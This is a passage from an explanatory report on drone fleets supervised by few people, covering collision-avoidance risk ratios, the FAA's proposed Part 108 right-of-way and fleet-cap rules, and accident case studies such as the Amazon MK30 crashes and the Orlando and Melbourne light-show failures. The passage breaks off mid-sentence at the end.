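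In that time, the software tracks the aircraft, predicts where it will pass if it keeps its course and speed, and decides whether it is a threat. If so, the drone moves up to 30 metres sideways, up or down while keeping its forward speed. It flies parallel to its planned route, then starts to return 20 seconds after the manoeuvre began. The software doesn't revise the manoeuvre once it has started, because there is too little time for a correction to help much.

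A supervisor has even less time to react, because the manoeuvre itself takes several seconds. The pilot who took 24.7 seconds to respond in the Asylon test would have acted after the aircraft had passed.

Callari and colleagues found that a drone should avoid another aircraft by moving at right angles to the plane that contains both directions of flight. This works better than steering directly away from the point where the aircraft is predicted to pass, because a camera measures an aircraft's direction well but its distance badly, and the resulting errors in the prediction lie mostly within that plane. For example, if a helicopter is crossing the drone's path at about the same height, the software may not be able to predict whether it will pass in front or behind, but it can predict the helicopter's height fairly reliably. The drone should therefore climb or descend rather than dodge sideways.

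### The risk ratio

To compare avoidance systems, engineers use the risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a near collision with the system ÷ chance of a near collision without it

A ratio of 0 means that the system prevents every near collision, and 1 means that it makes no difference. A ratio above 1 means that it causes more near collisions than it prevents. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, defines a near mid-air collision in the usual way, as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

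Callari and colleagues use the same kind of ratio but count much closer passes. For most types of aircraft, they count a collision when the aircraft enters a cylinder around the drone, 7 metres in radius and 7 metres high. They simulated the same 10,000 encounters with and without manoeuvres by the drone. When the drone stayed on its route, 980 encounters ended in a collision. When it could manoeuvre, using the better way of choosing a direction, 34 did. The system failed to prevent 25 of these and caused the other nine, which would not have happened if the drone had stayed on its route.

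Risk ratio: (25 + 9)/980 = 34/980 ≈ 0.035

Steering directly away from the aircraft gave 81 collisions, or a ratio of about 0.083, and caused 48 of them.

The overall ratio is lower because it includes balloons, which a delivery drone over Dallas will presumably meet less often than helicopters. Balloons account for 566 of the 980 collisions, and the drone avoided all but one of those. Without them, the ratio is 33/414, or about 0.080. That is still a large reduction in risk, but the ratio is more than twice the overall one.

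The result also depends on how much vertical room the drone has. When Callari and colleagues halved that room to 15 metres, the method that had done better did worse than the other, with a ratio of 0.127 against 0.088, because it relies mostly on climbing and descending. A company that flies under a low ceiling or just above rooftops can't assume it would get the ratio of 0.035.

### What the standards require

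The main US standard for small drones avoiding crewed aircraft is F3442, from the standards organisation ASTM International. According to *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), the 2020 edition capped the risk ratio at 0.30 against aircraft without ADS-B and at 0.18 against aircraft with it, which are easier to detect. ASTM has since replaced that edition with *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), which may have changed these limits, but its free summary doesn't give the numbers. RTCA, another US standards body, has separate standards, including DO-396. ASTM has adopted the DO-396 measure for near collisions between two drones but has not yet set a limit for them.

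Amazon's 0.035 can't be compared directly with ASTM's 0.30 because the two figures measure different things. If a drone on course for a direct hit moves 30 metres (about 98 feet) in any direction, it avoids the collision but remains within the 500 by 100 feet that define a near collision. A system could therefore prevent nearly every collision in Amazon's simulation and still do badly on ASTM's measure.

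The limit of 0.30 lets three in ten near collisions happen, but the comparison is with human pilots, who often don't see each other either. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* concludes from simulations that drones meeting the 2020 limits would be at least as safe as two crewed aircraft relying on their pilots' eyes. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), based on flight tests with 137 pilots, supports this. Eye tracking showed that the less experienced pilots often searched only a narrow part of the view. ASSURE adds that the pilot of a crewed aircraft typically can't see a small drone, so the drone has to do as well by itself as two pilots looking out for each other.

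A separate ASTM guide recommends measuring the ratio in simulation, since a developer can't send hundreds of drones towards real helicopters. It also recommends enough flight tests to check that the simulation models behave like the real system.

For one-to-many operations, it matters whether the ratio includes a human pilot. Take an invented radar system that prevents 90% of near collisions if the pilot responds in time and none if the pilot is late. With one drone, the pilot is late 5% of the time:

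0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

With thirty drones, the pilot is late 25% of the time:

0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.325

The system meets a limit of 0.30 with one drone but not with thirty, even though the radar is the same. A ratio measured with one drone per pilot is therefore poor evidence for operations with more drones per pilot. If the drone manoeuvres by itself, the supervisor's workload is no longer part of the calculation.

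Even with a good risk ratio, the number of near collisions can grow with the fleet, as it can under SORA's safety targets. ASTM expects encounters with small crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. If that applies to each drone separately, a fleet that keeps a hundred drones in the air could have up to 25 encounters a day. Most might pass without danger, but a supervisor who had to judge each one would then do so about once an hour on average, rather than once every four days.

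### How drones keep clear of each other

Wing and Zipline have flown in shared airspace around Dallas since 2024, and they avoid each other mainly by planning. Before a flight, each company's software shares where its drone will be and when. If the plan conflicts with one that another operator has already shared, the software changes the route or the departure time. During the flight, the system monitors whether each drone stays within its planned space. The supervisors don't have to call each other or watch the other company's drones.

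The FAA and NASA work with the companies on this project, but the companies run much of the system under a common technical standard. According to GAO, the FAA concluded from the project that industry can "effectively self govern many aspects" of drone traffic management. Under the proposed rule, approved data service providers would do this work. An operator could hire a provider or become its own, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*.

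According to the fact sheet, these providers could also help keep drones away from crewed aircraft. The Experimental Aircraft Association disagrees. In an analysis quoted by General Aviation News (2025), it says they offer "strictly a drone-to-drone service" that isn't compatible with air traffic control technology. For route sharing alone, the association seems right. A crop duster pilot doesn't send a route to Wing before spraying a field, so the software has nothing to compare with the drone's route.

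To avoid a crewed aircraft, a drone has to leave its planned route, which can put it in the path of another delivery drone. This is one reason Callari and colleagues keep the manoeuvre within a few tens of metres, even though a wider one would reduce the risk of hitting the helicopter.

The FAA generally forbids small drones from broadcasting their position over ADS-B because transmissions from so many drones could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. Drones do broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, for example over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but the FAA didn't design it for avoiding collisions. A researcher told GAO that the signal's range varies greatly between devices that all meet the FAA's standards.

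### Who should give way?

Under Part 107, a small drone gives way to every other aircraft. The FAA's August 2025 proposal for Part 108 would reverse this for some encounters. As the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises it, drones flying under the new rule would have the right of way by default. A crewed aircraft would keep it only if at least one of these applied:

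- it is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
- it is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports
- it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- it is over an area in the FAA's highest category of population density

The approved alternative would be a cheaper, portable form of electronic conspicuity, which is equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position to others. In Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas, the drones would also have to be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Elsewhere, a drone could meet a glider that wasn't broadcasting, and it would have no duty to avoid the glider and no equipment to detect it.

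The idea comes from an advisory committee, whose recommendations are in the FAA's *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022). The FAA told GAO that the committee's recommendation didn't account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or of police and defence flights with their broadcasts switched off. The 2025 proposal has much the same weakness. Under it, a police helicopter that had switched off ADS-B to hide its position could have to give way to a delivery drone.

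Drone operators argue that a drone can avoid only what it can detect, and that ADS-B gives them a longer warning than cameras or microphones do. It also gives them the other aircraft's speed and altitude, which helps in choosing a manoeuvre. Operators say relying on ADS-B would spare them from adding heavy sensors to every drone to find a few aircraft whose pilots could carry a small beacon. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, says the current patchwork of waivers and exemptions has limited how far companies can expand. Those limits might largely remain if every operator had to prove a new sensor before flying.

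Amazon's MK30 drone is designed to detect these aircraft with onboard equipment, which weakens the claim that the sensors are impractical. But the MK30 is a large delivery drone from one of the world's richest companies, and the published results come from simulations. A small inspection company could reasonably say it can't do the same.

### The pilots' objections

Agricultural pilots have the most obvious reason to object, because they work at the same heights as drones. Their association, the NAAA, wrote in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

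AOPA, which represents 300,000 mostly private pilots and aircraft owners, argues that pilots can't give way to drones they can't see. It cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that modelled aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The pilot's chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for the kind hobbyists fly.

This is the strongest objection to the proposal. If pilots spotted half of the drones on a collision course and avoided every one they spotted, the risk ratio would be 0.50, well above the 0.30 that ASTM's 2020 edition required of the drone. If they spotted 10%, it would be 0.90. Both examples overstate the pilots' chances, according to the study. Changing who must give way settles who is at fault after a collision, but it does little to prevent one. The drone's supervisor can't make up for what pilots miss, because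 an aircraft that the system hasn't detected won't appear on the supervisor's display.

The proposal could still be reasonable if drones hardly ever met such aircraft. AOPA says the FAA wrongly assumes they rarely meet, and lists the crop spraying, emergency services, inspections and seaplane flights that take place below 500 feet. But the list doesn't show how often a drone would meet an aircraft doing one of these things. The FAA asked the public for data on aircraft flying below 500 feet in controlled airspace with ADS-B switched off, which suggests it didn't have good figures either.

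AOPA also objects that the rule would be hard to follow in flight. Right of way has traditionally depended on how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre, and a drone that can stop and hover is more manoeuvrable than almost any other aircraft. Under the proposal, right of way would also depend on the population below, so a pilot could lose it by crossing an invisible boundary. AOPA reads the proposal as giving drones priority near structures, even over aircraft that broadcast their position. AOPA would accept this only in limited cases, such as a highly visible drone hovering beside a tower to inspect it.

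The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025), many of whose members are adding drones to their fleets, objects to the right-of-way changes but is more willing to require beacons. It wants every aircraft to be electronically visible. Drones would then give way to all other aircraft below 500 feet, and NBAA would drop the special rule for shielded flight as no longer necessary.

| | New broadcasting duty for crewed aircraft | Must drones detect aircraft that don't broadcast? | Who gives way? |
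|---|---|---|---|
| FAA proposal, 2025 | None, but broadcasting preserves the right of way in most places | Only in Class B and C airspace and over the densest areas | Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast, with exceptions |
| AOPA | None; voluntary, with subsidised devices | Yes, everywhere | Drones, with a few exceptions |
| NBAA | All aircraft, using portable devices if they wish | Not necessary if every aircraft broadcasts | Drones, below 500 feet |

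### Who pays for automated avoidance?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that drones should avoid aircraft automatically where they can. They disagree about who should pay to make that possible. If drones have to detect every other aircraft, drone companies pay for the sensors and lose some payload or range to the extra weight. If crewed aircraft have to broadcast their position, their owners pay for the devices. If neither is required, the people in aircraft that don't broadcast bear the risk of a collision, because the drone has nobody on board.

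AOPA says the cost should fall on "the new entrant". It points out that crewed aviation pays taxes and fees into the federal aviation trust fund, while drone operators haven't had to. If pilots have to buy beacons, AOPA wants the government to subsidise the beacons, as it did with rebates before the 2020 ADS-B requirement.

Some pilots worry more about how ADS-B could be used against them than about the price of the device. One pilots' group told GAO that its members fear the FAA or the police could use it to enforce noise rules. A portable device may also work less well than its owner thinks. In government tests, the signal depended on where in the cockpit the device was mounted, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built. A pilot with a badly placed beacon might believe they had the right of way while the drone received no signal. AOPA adds that the proposed beacons would transmit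 only to other aircraft, not to ADS-B ground stations, so it wants a receiver on every drone.

The FAA received about 3,100 comments on the proposal, and more than half discussed right of way. On January 28, 2026, it reopened the comment period for 14 days on right of way and electronic conspicuity. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B for all crewed flights below 500 feet, but left it out of the proposal because of the cost and burden. Many commenters supported wider use of ADS-B or cheaper devices, and some said that requiring such equipment on crewed aircraft was the only workable option. A smaller group wanted drone operators to bear more of the cost.

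The FAA's questions suggest it was leaning toward putting the duty on crewed aircraft. All seven are about making those aircraft detectable, including which devices exist, how soon others could reach the market, whether they could keep the user anonymous, and whether they should warn the pilot of a fault. None is about the cost of putting better sensors on drones. The FAA also said that the commenters who preferred to put the duty on drones hadn't solved the practical problems others had raised. It could still decide otherwise in the final rule.

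A week after the FAA reopened the comments, GAO published its report, which found that the planning for either approach was incomplete. The FAA wants all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically in a future airspace system, with the first parts working by about 2035. Drones can't use ADS-B for this, so sharing their positions will require a new two-way communication technology. The FAA hadn't said who would develop it, what it would cost or when each stage should be ready. Its roadmap for detect and avoid runs to 2030 but lists no milestones after 2026. FAA officials told GAO that they had put their limited resources into the new rule and the waivers instead.

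The FAA has had minimum standards for a low-cost traffic beacon, a simpler device for today's aircraft, but when GAO asked, no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of the development costs. Officials at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent agency, also told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. Yet the 2025 proposal would let drones rely on only ADS-B and the approved beacons across most of the airspace it covers.

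GAO recommended that the FAA set out roles, estimated costs and technical milestones, and the department agreed. Until there is a better system, a company that wants one person to supervise many drones must show, for each area, that its drones can detect the aircraft that fly there, or that hardly any of those aircraft fly without broadcasting their position.

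## What happens when several drones fail at once?

If two or three drones fail for unrelated reasons, the automatic protections on each one are supposed to handle the failure, even if the supervisor is busy. A storm or a bad software update is harder to handle because it can affect the whole fleet at once. One person may then face fifty emergencies, and the same event can also stop the automatic protections from working.

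### The protections on each drone

A pilot with a hundred drones can't rescue them one at a time, so the FAA's 2025 waiver for Wing requires protections that work on each drone separately. If the pilot loses the link to a drone, the drone must first fly a preset route intended to restore the link immediately. If that fails, it must follow the lost-link procedure in Wing's application. As under the Flytrex waiver, an automatic return home must stay inside the geofence, and each drone needs an independent flight termination system in case the command system fails.

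The crew must check the termination system and the geofence before every flight. Wing's waiver doesn't specify whether the termination system must start automatically or whether the pilot may trigger it over a separate link.

The FAA's exemption for UPS describes a drone, the Matternet M2, that responds to failures fully automatically. It releases a parachute when its onboard fault-management system detects that the drone can no longer fly safely. Crossing the geofence also triggers the parachute, which has its own battery in case the main power fails. If a failure of the main flight computer cuts the link for longer than a set time, the drone flies to the nearest of several preselected safety zones and lands.

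| Protection | What sets it off | Does it need the supervisor? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost-link procedure | Loss of the command link | No |
| Parachute on UPS's drone | Unsafe flight, or crossing the geofence | No |
| Emergency landing command | The pilot's decision | Yes |
| Transfer to a backup control station | Failure of the control software | Yes |
| Check of the geofence and termination system | Every flight | Someone must make sure it happens before take-off |

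Amazon's MK30 drone can also land by itself after certain problems, using onboard sensors to find a clear spot. In November 2025, one clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery in Waco, Texas. It then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Its propellers were damaged, but nobody was hurt.

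Protections that need a pilot work less well for a large fleet. If UPS's control software fails, the pilot transfers the drone to a backup station, then tries to reconnect or land it. With thirty drones per pilot and 20 seconds per transfer, the last drone would wait almost ten minutes.

An automatic response that is safe for one drone may not be safe for a hundred. Suppose a hundred drones lose contact at the same time and all fly home to a base that can land one every 30 seconds. The last would wait about 50 minutes, probably longer than its battery lasts. Sending each drone to the nearest safety zone spreads them out, as long as there are enough zones. UPS also planned to make a mass loss of contact less likely by giving its control room fibre, cable and cellular connections.

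Wing's waiver requires the pilot to ensure that the failure of an individual system doesn't interfere with any other drone or cause an accident involving one. Giving the pilot this duty is odd, because containing a failure depends mostly on how engineers design the software, radio links and routes.

Two Amazon drones collided during a test in September 2024, the kind of accident this condition should prevent. DroneDJ attributes the collision to operator error during a simulated motor failure and says Amazon later revised its test procedures. But isolating drones from each other can't help with a fault that every drone already has, because the fault doesn't need to spread.

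### Handing over the troubled drone

A single emergency can absorb a supervisor's attention while the other drones go unwatched. At the July 2025 meeting of the m:N Working Group, Mike Politowicz of NASA's Langley Research Center described a way to avoid this. According to Aptima, an operator would hand an "unhealthy" aircraft to a colleague, who would focus only on it. The decision would take into account how quickly the necessary tasks could be done and whether they required sustained attention. A drone that needs only one command presumably isn't worth handing over, since explaining the problem would take longer than fixing it.

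Suppose a pilot has 20 drones and one needs ten minutes of continuous attention. Without a handover, the other 19 go unwatched for all ten minutes, while a 30-second handover reduces that to 30 seconds.

The pilot could instead keep the troubled drone and hand over the other 19. The colleague wouldn't have to learn the history of the emergency, but would take over 19 drones instead of one and might already have 20 others. NASA planned to publish recommendations on how to organise the team and its communication links for handovers.

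An extra person can also make things worse if the roles are unclear, as happened in the operations Eurocontrol's Andrew Hately described. During a handover, each person could easily believe the other was responsible for the drone. Pilots who share a cockpit guard against this with a spoken exchange in which one gives up control, the other accepts it, and the first confirms. A control room could do the same and have the software show one responsible person for every drone.

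Chris Lyman of the US Army also raised a security problem. The system has to verify that the person taking over is entitled to control the aircraft, and someone has to determine whether the system itself is compromised.

Handover works only while somebody is free. If five people supervise a hundred drones and ten need continuous attention, the team can take on only five of those ten, and nobody is left to watch the other ninety.

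### Fifty drones and one bad update

How often this happens depends on whether the drones fail independently. Suppose a company keeps 50 drones in the air for eight hours a day, and each has one fault per 1,000 flight hours. The supervisor then sees

50 × 1/1,000 = 0.05 faults per hour,

or one every 20 hours. If each takes five minutes to deal with, the chance that another drone develops a fault during that time is about

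49 × 1/1,000 × 5/60 ≈ 0.4%.

Two faults would therefore overlap about once every 4,900 hours, or every 20 months. Three would occur within five minutes of each other about once in 800 years. One supervisor with a colleague on call would seem to be enough.

Now suppose the company updates the software on all 50 drones every month, and one update in 1,000 contains a serious fault that testing missed. On average, this happens once every 83 years, which is still about ten times as often as three independent faults in five minutes, and it affects 50 drones instead of three. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event affects many aircraft at the same time.

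The usual tests of reliability can easily miss such a fault. If a fleet flies EASA's 3,000 failure-free test hours on the same dry days, those hours provide almost no evidence of how the software behaves in rain. The drones would also share any mistake in their map and fly in the same wind.

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few drones first, though a fault that appears only in rain could still go unnoticed during a week of dry weather. Wing's waiver treats software upgrades as maintenance, so Wing has to log them for each drone. The log would help Wing find the drones with a bad update, but it wouldn't stop the update from reaching the whole fleet on the same day.

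### Amazon's test crashes

On December 16, 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones crashed four minutes apart at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Each cut power to its six propellers in midair, the first at 217 feet and the second at 183. The software had wrongly registered a landing because of faulty readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

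The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" (quoted from a copy of its record, RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*). It is less clear whether rain played a part. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain and that the drones were flying in a light rain. But FLYING reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day.

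A supervisor could have done almost nothing once the propellers stopped. An object dropped from 217 feet reaches the ground in just under four seconds, ignoring air resistance. The crew in the Asylon flight test took about that long, on average, to start an avoidance manoeuvre. After the first crash, the crew operating these drones had four minutes to keep others on the ground. If the second drone was already flying, saving it would have been harder, because it had to land eventually and the fault was in the software that detected landings.

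The earlier model, the MK27, had a safeguard against this kind of error. Besides the lidar, it had two metal prongs that the ground pushed in when the drone landed. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the system was designed to confirm a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30.

Amazon called the report misleading and said nobody should assume the old system would have prevented the crashes. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Nobody has shown whether the prongs would have prevented the crashes, but a switch that the ground pushes in is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a laser. A second lidar running the same software would have been a much poorer backup, since both could give the same wrong height.

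This also affects what "independent" should mean for a flight termination system. A parachute with its own battery can still open after a power failure. But it might not open if its release system relies on the same height reading as the flight software, and that reading wrongly shows the drone already on the ground.

Amazon paused its commercial flights in January 2025, though it said the crashes weren't the "primary reason". It had found that dust in Arizona could also interfere with the height readings. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on March 12, and deliveries resumed in April. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so a wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident.

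The damage was limited because Amazon was testing the update on its own range. If it had installed the same update across a delivery fleet, the drones might have fallen on streets and gardens.

### Two drones and one crane

On October 1, 2025, two MK30s making commercial flights in Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same construction crane about nine minutes apart. No software fault seems to have been involved. The NTSB's narratives, reproduced in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025), give the sequence:

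- 6:58 am: Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions on the route.
- 7:30–8:00: Workers put up the crane.
- 9:49:03: The first drone's data stops about 150 feet west of the crane.
- 9:56:25: The second drone leaves the delivery centre.
- 9:58:08: Amazon loses contact with the second drone about 160 feet east of the crane.

Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area twice a day, so the next scan wasn't due until about midday. The geofence didn't help because the planned route itself led into the crane. It isn't clear why the drones' own sensors didn't prevent the collisions. The heights are also puzzling, because the planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, but the crane operator estimated the drones struck at 150 to 165 feet.

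A supervisor probably couldn't have saved the first drone without knowing about the crane. But the second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped, so someone could have kept it on the ground. The NTSB's narratives don't explain why nobody did.

One possible explanation is that a crash can look like an ordinary lost link at first, because the data stops in both cases. A supervisor who knows that drones are programmed to handle a lost link may reasonably wait for the drone to reappear while the next flight leaves.

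The system could guard against this by closing the stretch of route where a drone disappeared until someone confirms what happened. A false alarm would delay a few parcels. This rule would also work for obstacles nobody had thought of, and it wouldn't require a busy supervisor to connect two events several minutes apart.

Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the collisions and said it would resume them a day later, according to Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. Its internal review found no fault in the system, and it added visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*. The added inspections should help Amazon notice a new crane sooner, but they don't stop a second drone from following the first into an obstacle that the inspectors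 missed.

AOPA told the FAA that two drones crashing into the same obstacle seemed to indicate "a systemic problem". That seems right, even if every component worked as designed, because both drones relied on the same out-of-date information about the route.

### When a light show goes wrong

Light shows have the most drones per supervisor and some of the largest failures. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) describes a serious failure in a swarm of about a thousand drones over Sydney's Darling Harbour in May 2026. Investigators have published detailed findings on two earlier accidents, in Orlando and Melbourne.

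The Orlando show, on December 21, 2024, was supposed to use 500 drones. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five of them weren't accepting the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, got all 500 onto the network about five minutes before the show, and restarted the whole fleet. They then removed two drones that still had problems, and all the others showed green.

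But nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths, and the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees, enough to move a drone 100 metres from the centre of rotation by about 12 metres. The drones rose unevenly, and some collided as they moved into their first picture. About 48 drones, roughly one in ten, were affected. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

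Checks on individual drones couldn't catch this mistake because it was in data all the drones shared. The geofence wasn't a separate defence either, because the rotation brought it too close to the audience and someone had also set it at 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre. A person checking the fence against the show file might have found that they matched, even though both were in the wrong place. Measuring the distance from the fence to the audience would have been a better check.

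The pilot's best chance to prevent the accident was before take-off. After the collisions, he considered pausing the show but judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish, because of the steps involved in a pause and the paths the drones would take. They landed without further trouble. He may have been right, but a pause command isn't much use if the pilot has to work out during an emergency whether it will make things worse.

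Sky Elements, the operator, proposed allowing more time on site, training its pilots further, and having the chief pilot or a second in command verify every step before a show. The extra time may matter as much as the extra person checking, since the crew had been fixing problems until just before the launch. In September 2026, the NTSB concluded that several preventable errors before and during the show led to the crash.

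Wind was the shared cause of the failures in Melbourne. On July 14, 2023, a pilot launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour, in Docklands. The wind at times reached double the drones' limit of 8 metres per second (about 18 mph), according to DroneXL (2025). Errors appeared within 30 seconds, and the pilot put the drones into a hold. UAS Vision's *Strong Winds Blamed for 427 Drones Falling into River* recounts that the pilot then tried to bring them back individually, but 427 were lost. At five seconds per drone, returning all 500 would have taken more than 40 minutes.

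According to an early account by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), some failsafes activated, but several drones left the geofenced area. A geofence can trigger a drone's attempt to turn back, but the drone can't return if the wind is too strong for its motors. The ATSB recorded no injuries, probably in part because the show was over water.

The pilot could have acted sooner with better information. According to Australian Aviation's *Wind caused 427 drones to plummet into Yarra River*, the pilot didn't know the software could display the wind speed affecting the drones. The lessons for operators in the ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) include using effective checklists and knowing what data the system can provide. An alert would have been more useful than the display, because the pilot wouldn't have needed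 to know where to find the wind speed.

The automation also made the accident harder to stop. According to the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the pilot could see that many drones were out of position shortly after launch, but the swarm automatically began moving towards the show area anyway. The software could have required the drones to be in position before they moved. The wind would still have been too strong for them, but the pilot would have had a chance to end the show near the launch site.

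## What would the new US drone rule put in place of a ratio, and who answers for the fleet?

Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, a company could not give anyone more drones than that person could handle safely, but the rule sets no fixed ratio. The drone's manufacturer would have a large say in that number. Companies flying under the simpler of two kinds of approval would also have a fleet cap. Flights would no longer have a remote pilot in command, and the company would answer to the FAA instead.

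The rule isn't final yet. Congress told the FAA to publish a proposal by September 2024, according to Ryan, but the agency didn't do so until August 7, 2025. It then had 16 months, until December 7, 2026, to issue the final rule. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the White House that reviews new regulations, received the final text on July 10 and was still reviewing it on December 3.

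The final rule may differ from the proposal in important ways. The FAA once proposed requiring drones to send their Remote ID over a network, then left this out of the final Remote ID rule (DroneXL, 2025).

### Permits and fleet caps

A company could apply for a permit or a certificate. Permits would be for lower-risk work, and the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the agency could issue them promptly. Each permit would last two years and cover one of eight types of operation, so a company that wanted to deliver parcels and inspect pipelines would need two. For both permits and certificates, the FAA would also have to approve the area where the company flies.

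The limits in the table come mainly from DroneXL. The population categories run from 1, the least crowded, to 5. "Civic interest" means work under a government contract, such as wildlife conservation or disaster response.

| Type of permit | Most active aircraft | Maximum weight | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb | 3 |
| Agriculture | 10 or 25 (accounts differ) | 1,320 lb | 1 |
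| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
| Civic interest | 25 | 110 lb | 3, or any if lives are in imminent danger |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb | 2 |
| Flight tests | No cap | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb | 3 |

Sources disagree on the fleet cap for agriculture. DroneXL and the aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, give 10 aircraft, while DroneLife and Woolpert's *Part 108*, a mapping company's guide, give 25. Nilsson cites section 108.460(c) for the limit of 10 but section 108.445 for the agricultural permit, so that limit may belong to another permit, such as the one for training.

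How many drones the cap allows also depends on what "active" means. DroneXL describes the cap as a limit on the registered aircraft in a company's fleet, and DroneLife as a limit on how many the company operates at once. A delivery company with 300 drones, 200 of them charging at any given time, would exceed the first limit but comply with the second.

On either reading, the cap limits how much harm one fault can do. If a bad software update brings down every drone a delivery company has in the air, it brings down at most 100. But the cap applies to each company separately, so ten companies that installed the same update on the same model could together lose 1,000.

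### Certificates and safety management

A certificate would remove the fleet cap and raise the weight limit for delivery drones to 110 pounds. It would cover only delivery, agriculture, surveying and civic interest work. The FAA would review each operation thoroughly before issuing a certificate and would supervise the company more closely afterwards. The company would need a training programme, assessments of its communications and of the risk to people on the ground, and a safety management system (SMS).

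A safety management system (SMS) is a set of procedures a company uses to look for hazards in its own operation, decide what to do about them, and check whether its measures work. The FAA has required US airlines to have one since 2018. Part 5 of its rules sets out what an SMS must contain, including a way for employees to report hazards and a named executive who has the final say over operations and controls the money and staff. Nilsson notes that someone who runs a certificated operation alone would be exempt from several of these requirements.

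For the largest fleets, the SMS would serve much of the purpose of the limit on drones per person in a waiver. Suppose a company wants to go from 20 drones per person to 30. Under an SMS, it should consider what new hazards the change could create, work out what happens when several of the 30 need help at once, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. After the change, it should keep monitoring safety, for example by checking whether people take longer to respond to alerts.

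A company that does this analysis honestly will probably find a better number than a regulator could write into a national rule. But a company could also produce the paperwork without doing the analysis honestly, and an inspector would find it harder to prove that an analysis was careless than to count drones.

### The supervisor and the flight coordinators

An operations supervisor and flight coordinators would replace the remote pilot in command. The supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. The coordinators would watch the aircraft and intervene when necessary. Neither role would require a pilot certificate or an FAA medical certificate, but the Transportation Security Administration would vet people in both, and the vetting could include a fingerprint check for a criminal record.

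A coordinator would need at least five hours' experience with the make and model of drone within the past 12 months. The proposal also limits working time to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. As DroneXL describes it, the experience requirement doesn't depend on how many drones are in the air, so five hours with a single drone might qualify someone to watch twenty. The FAA's exemption for UPS is stricter because it requires pilots to train with the largest number of drones they will supervise.

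Some flights might not have a coordinator. According to DroneXL, a company would need one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for it, so with the FAA's acceptance a manufacturer could sell a drone that flies with nobody watching. Under that reading, a company could comply with any limit on drones per coordinator by buying a model that doesn't need one. But NAAA, the agricultural pilots' association, reads the proposal as requiring every operator to have a qualified coordinator, and the FAA's fact sheet lists the coordinator as one of two required positions.

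### How many drones per coordinator?

Section 108.210(b) of the proposal, in Nilsson's paraphrase, would bar a company from assigning a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions". DroneXL adds that the manufacturer's operating instructions would have to state how many aircraft one coordinator can fly. According to the FAA's fact sheet, the agency would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case.

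Under these provisions, the manufacturer might set a ceiling, the company might choose a lower number that suits its sites and staff, and the FAA might review that choice. This would be close to the European arrangement, in which the flight manual sets the maximum and the national authority writes a ratio on the permit. But the fact sheet doesn't explain what the FAA would look for, and if the agency has to judge each operation separately, the new system could work much like the waivers.

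The part about emergencies is the hardest to satisfy. A manufacturer couldn't satisfy it with the Oregon State study of Wing's pilots, for instance, because no drone in those trials needed individual help. The Asylon flight test would be more useful because it included emergencies.

The proposed flight tests would provide much weaker evidence. According to DroneXL, a manufacturer must fly the aircraft for 150 hours without a failure that leads to an unsafe condition. By the rule of three, this supports 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

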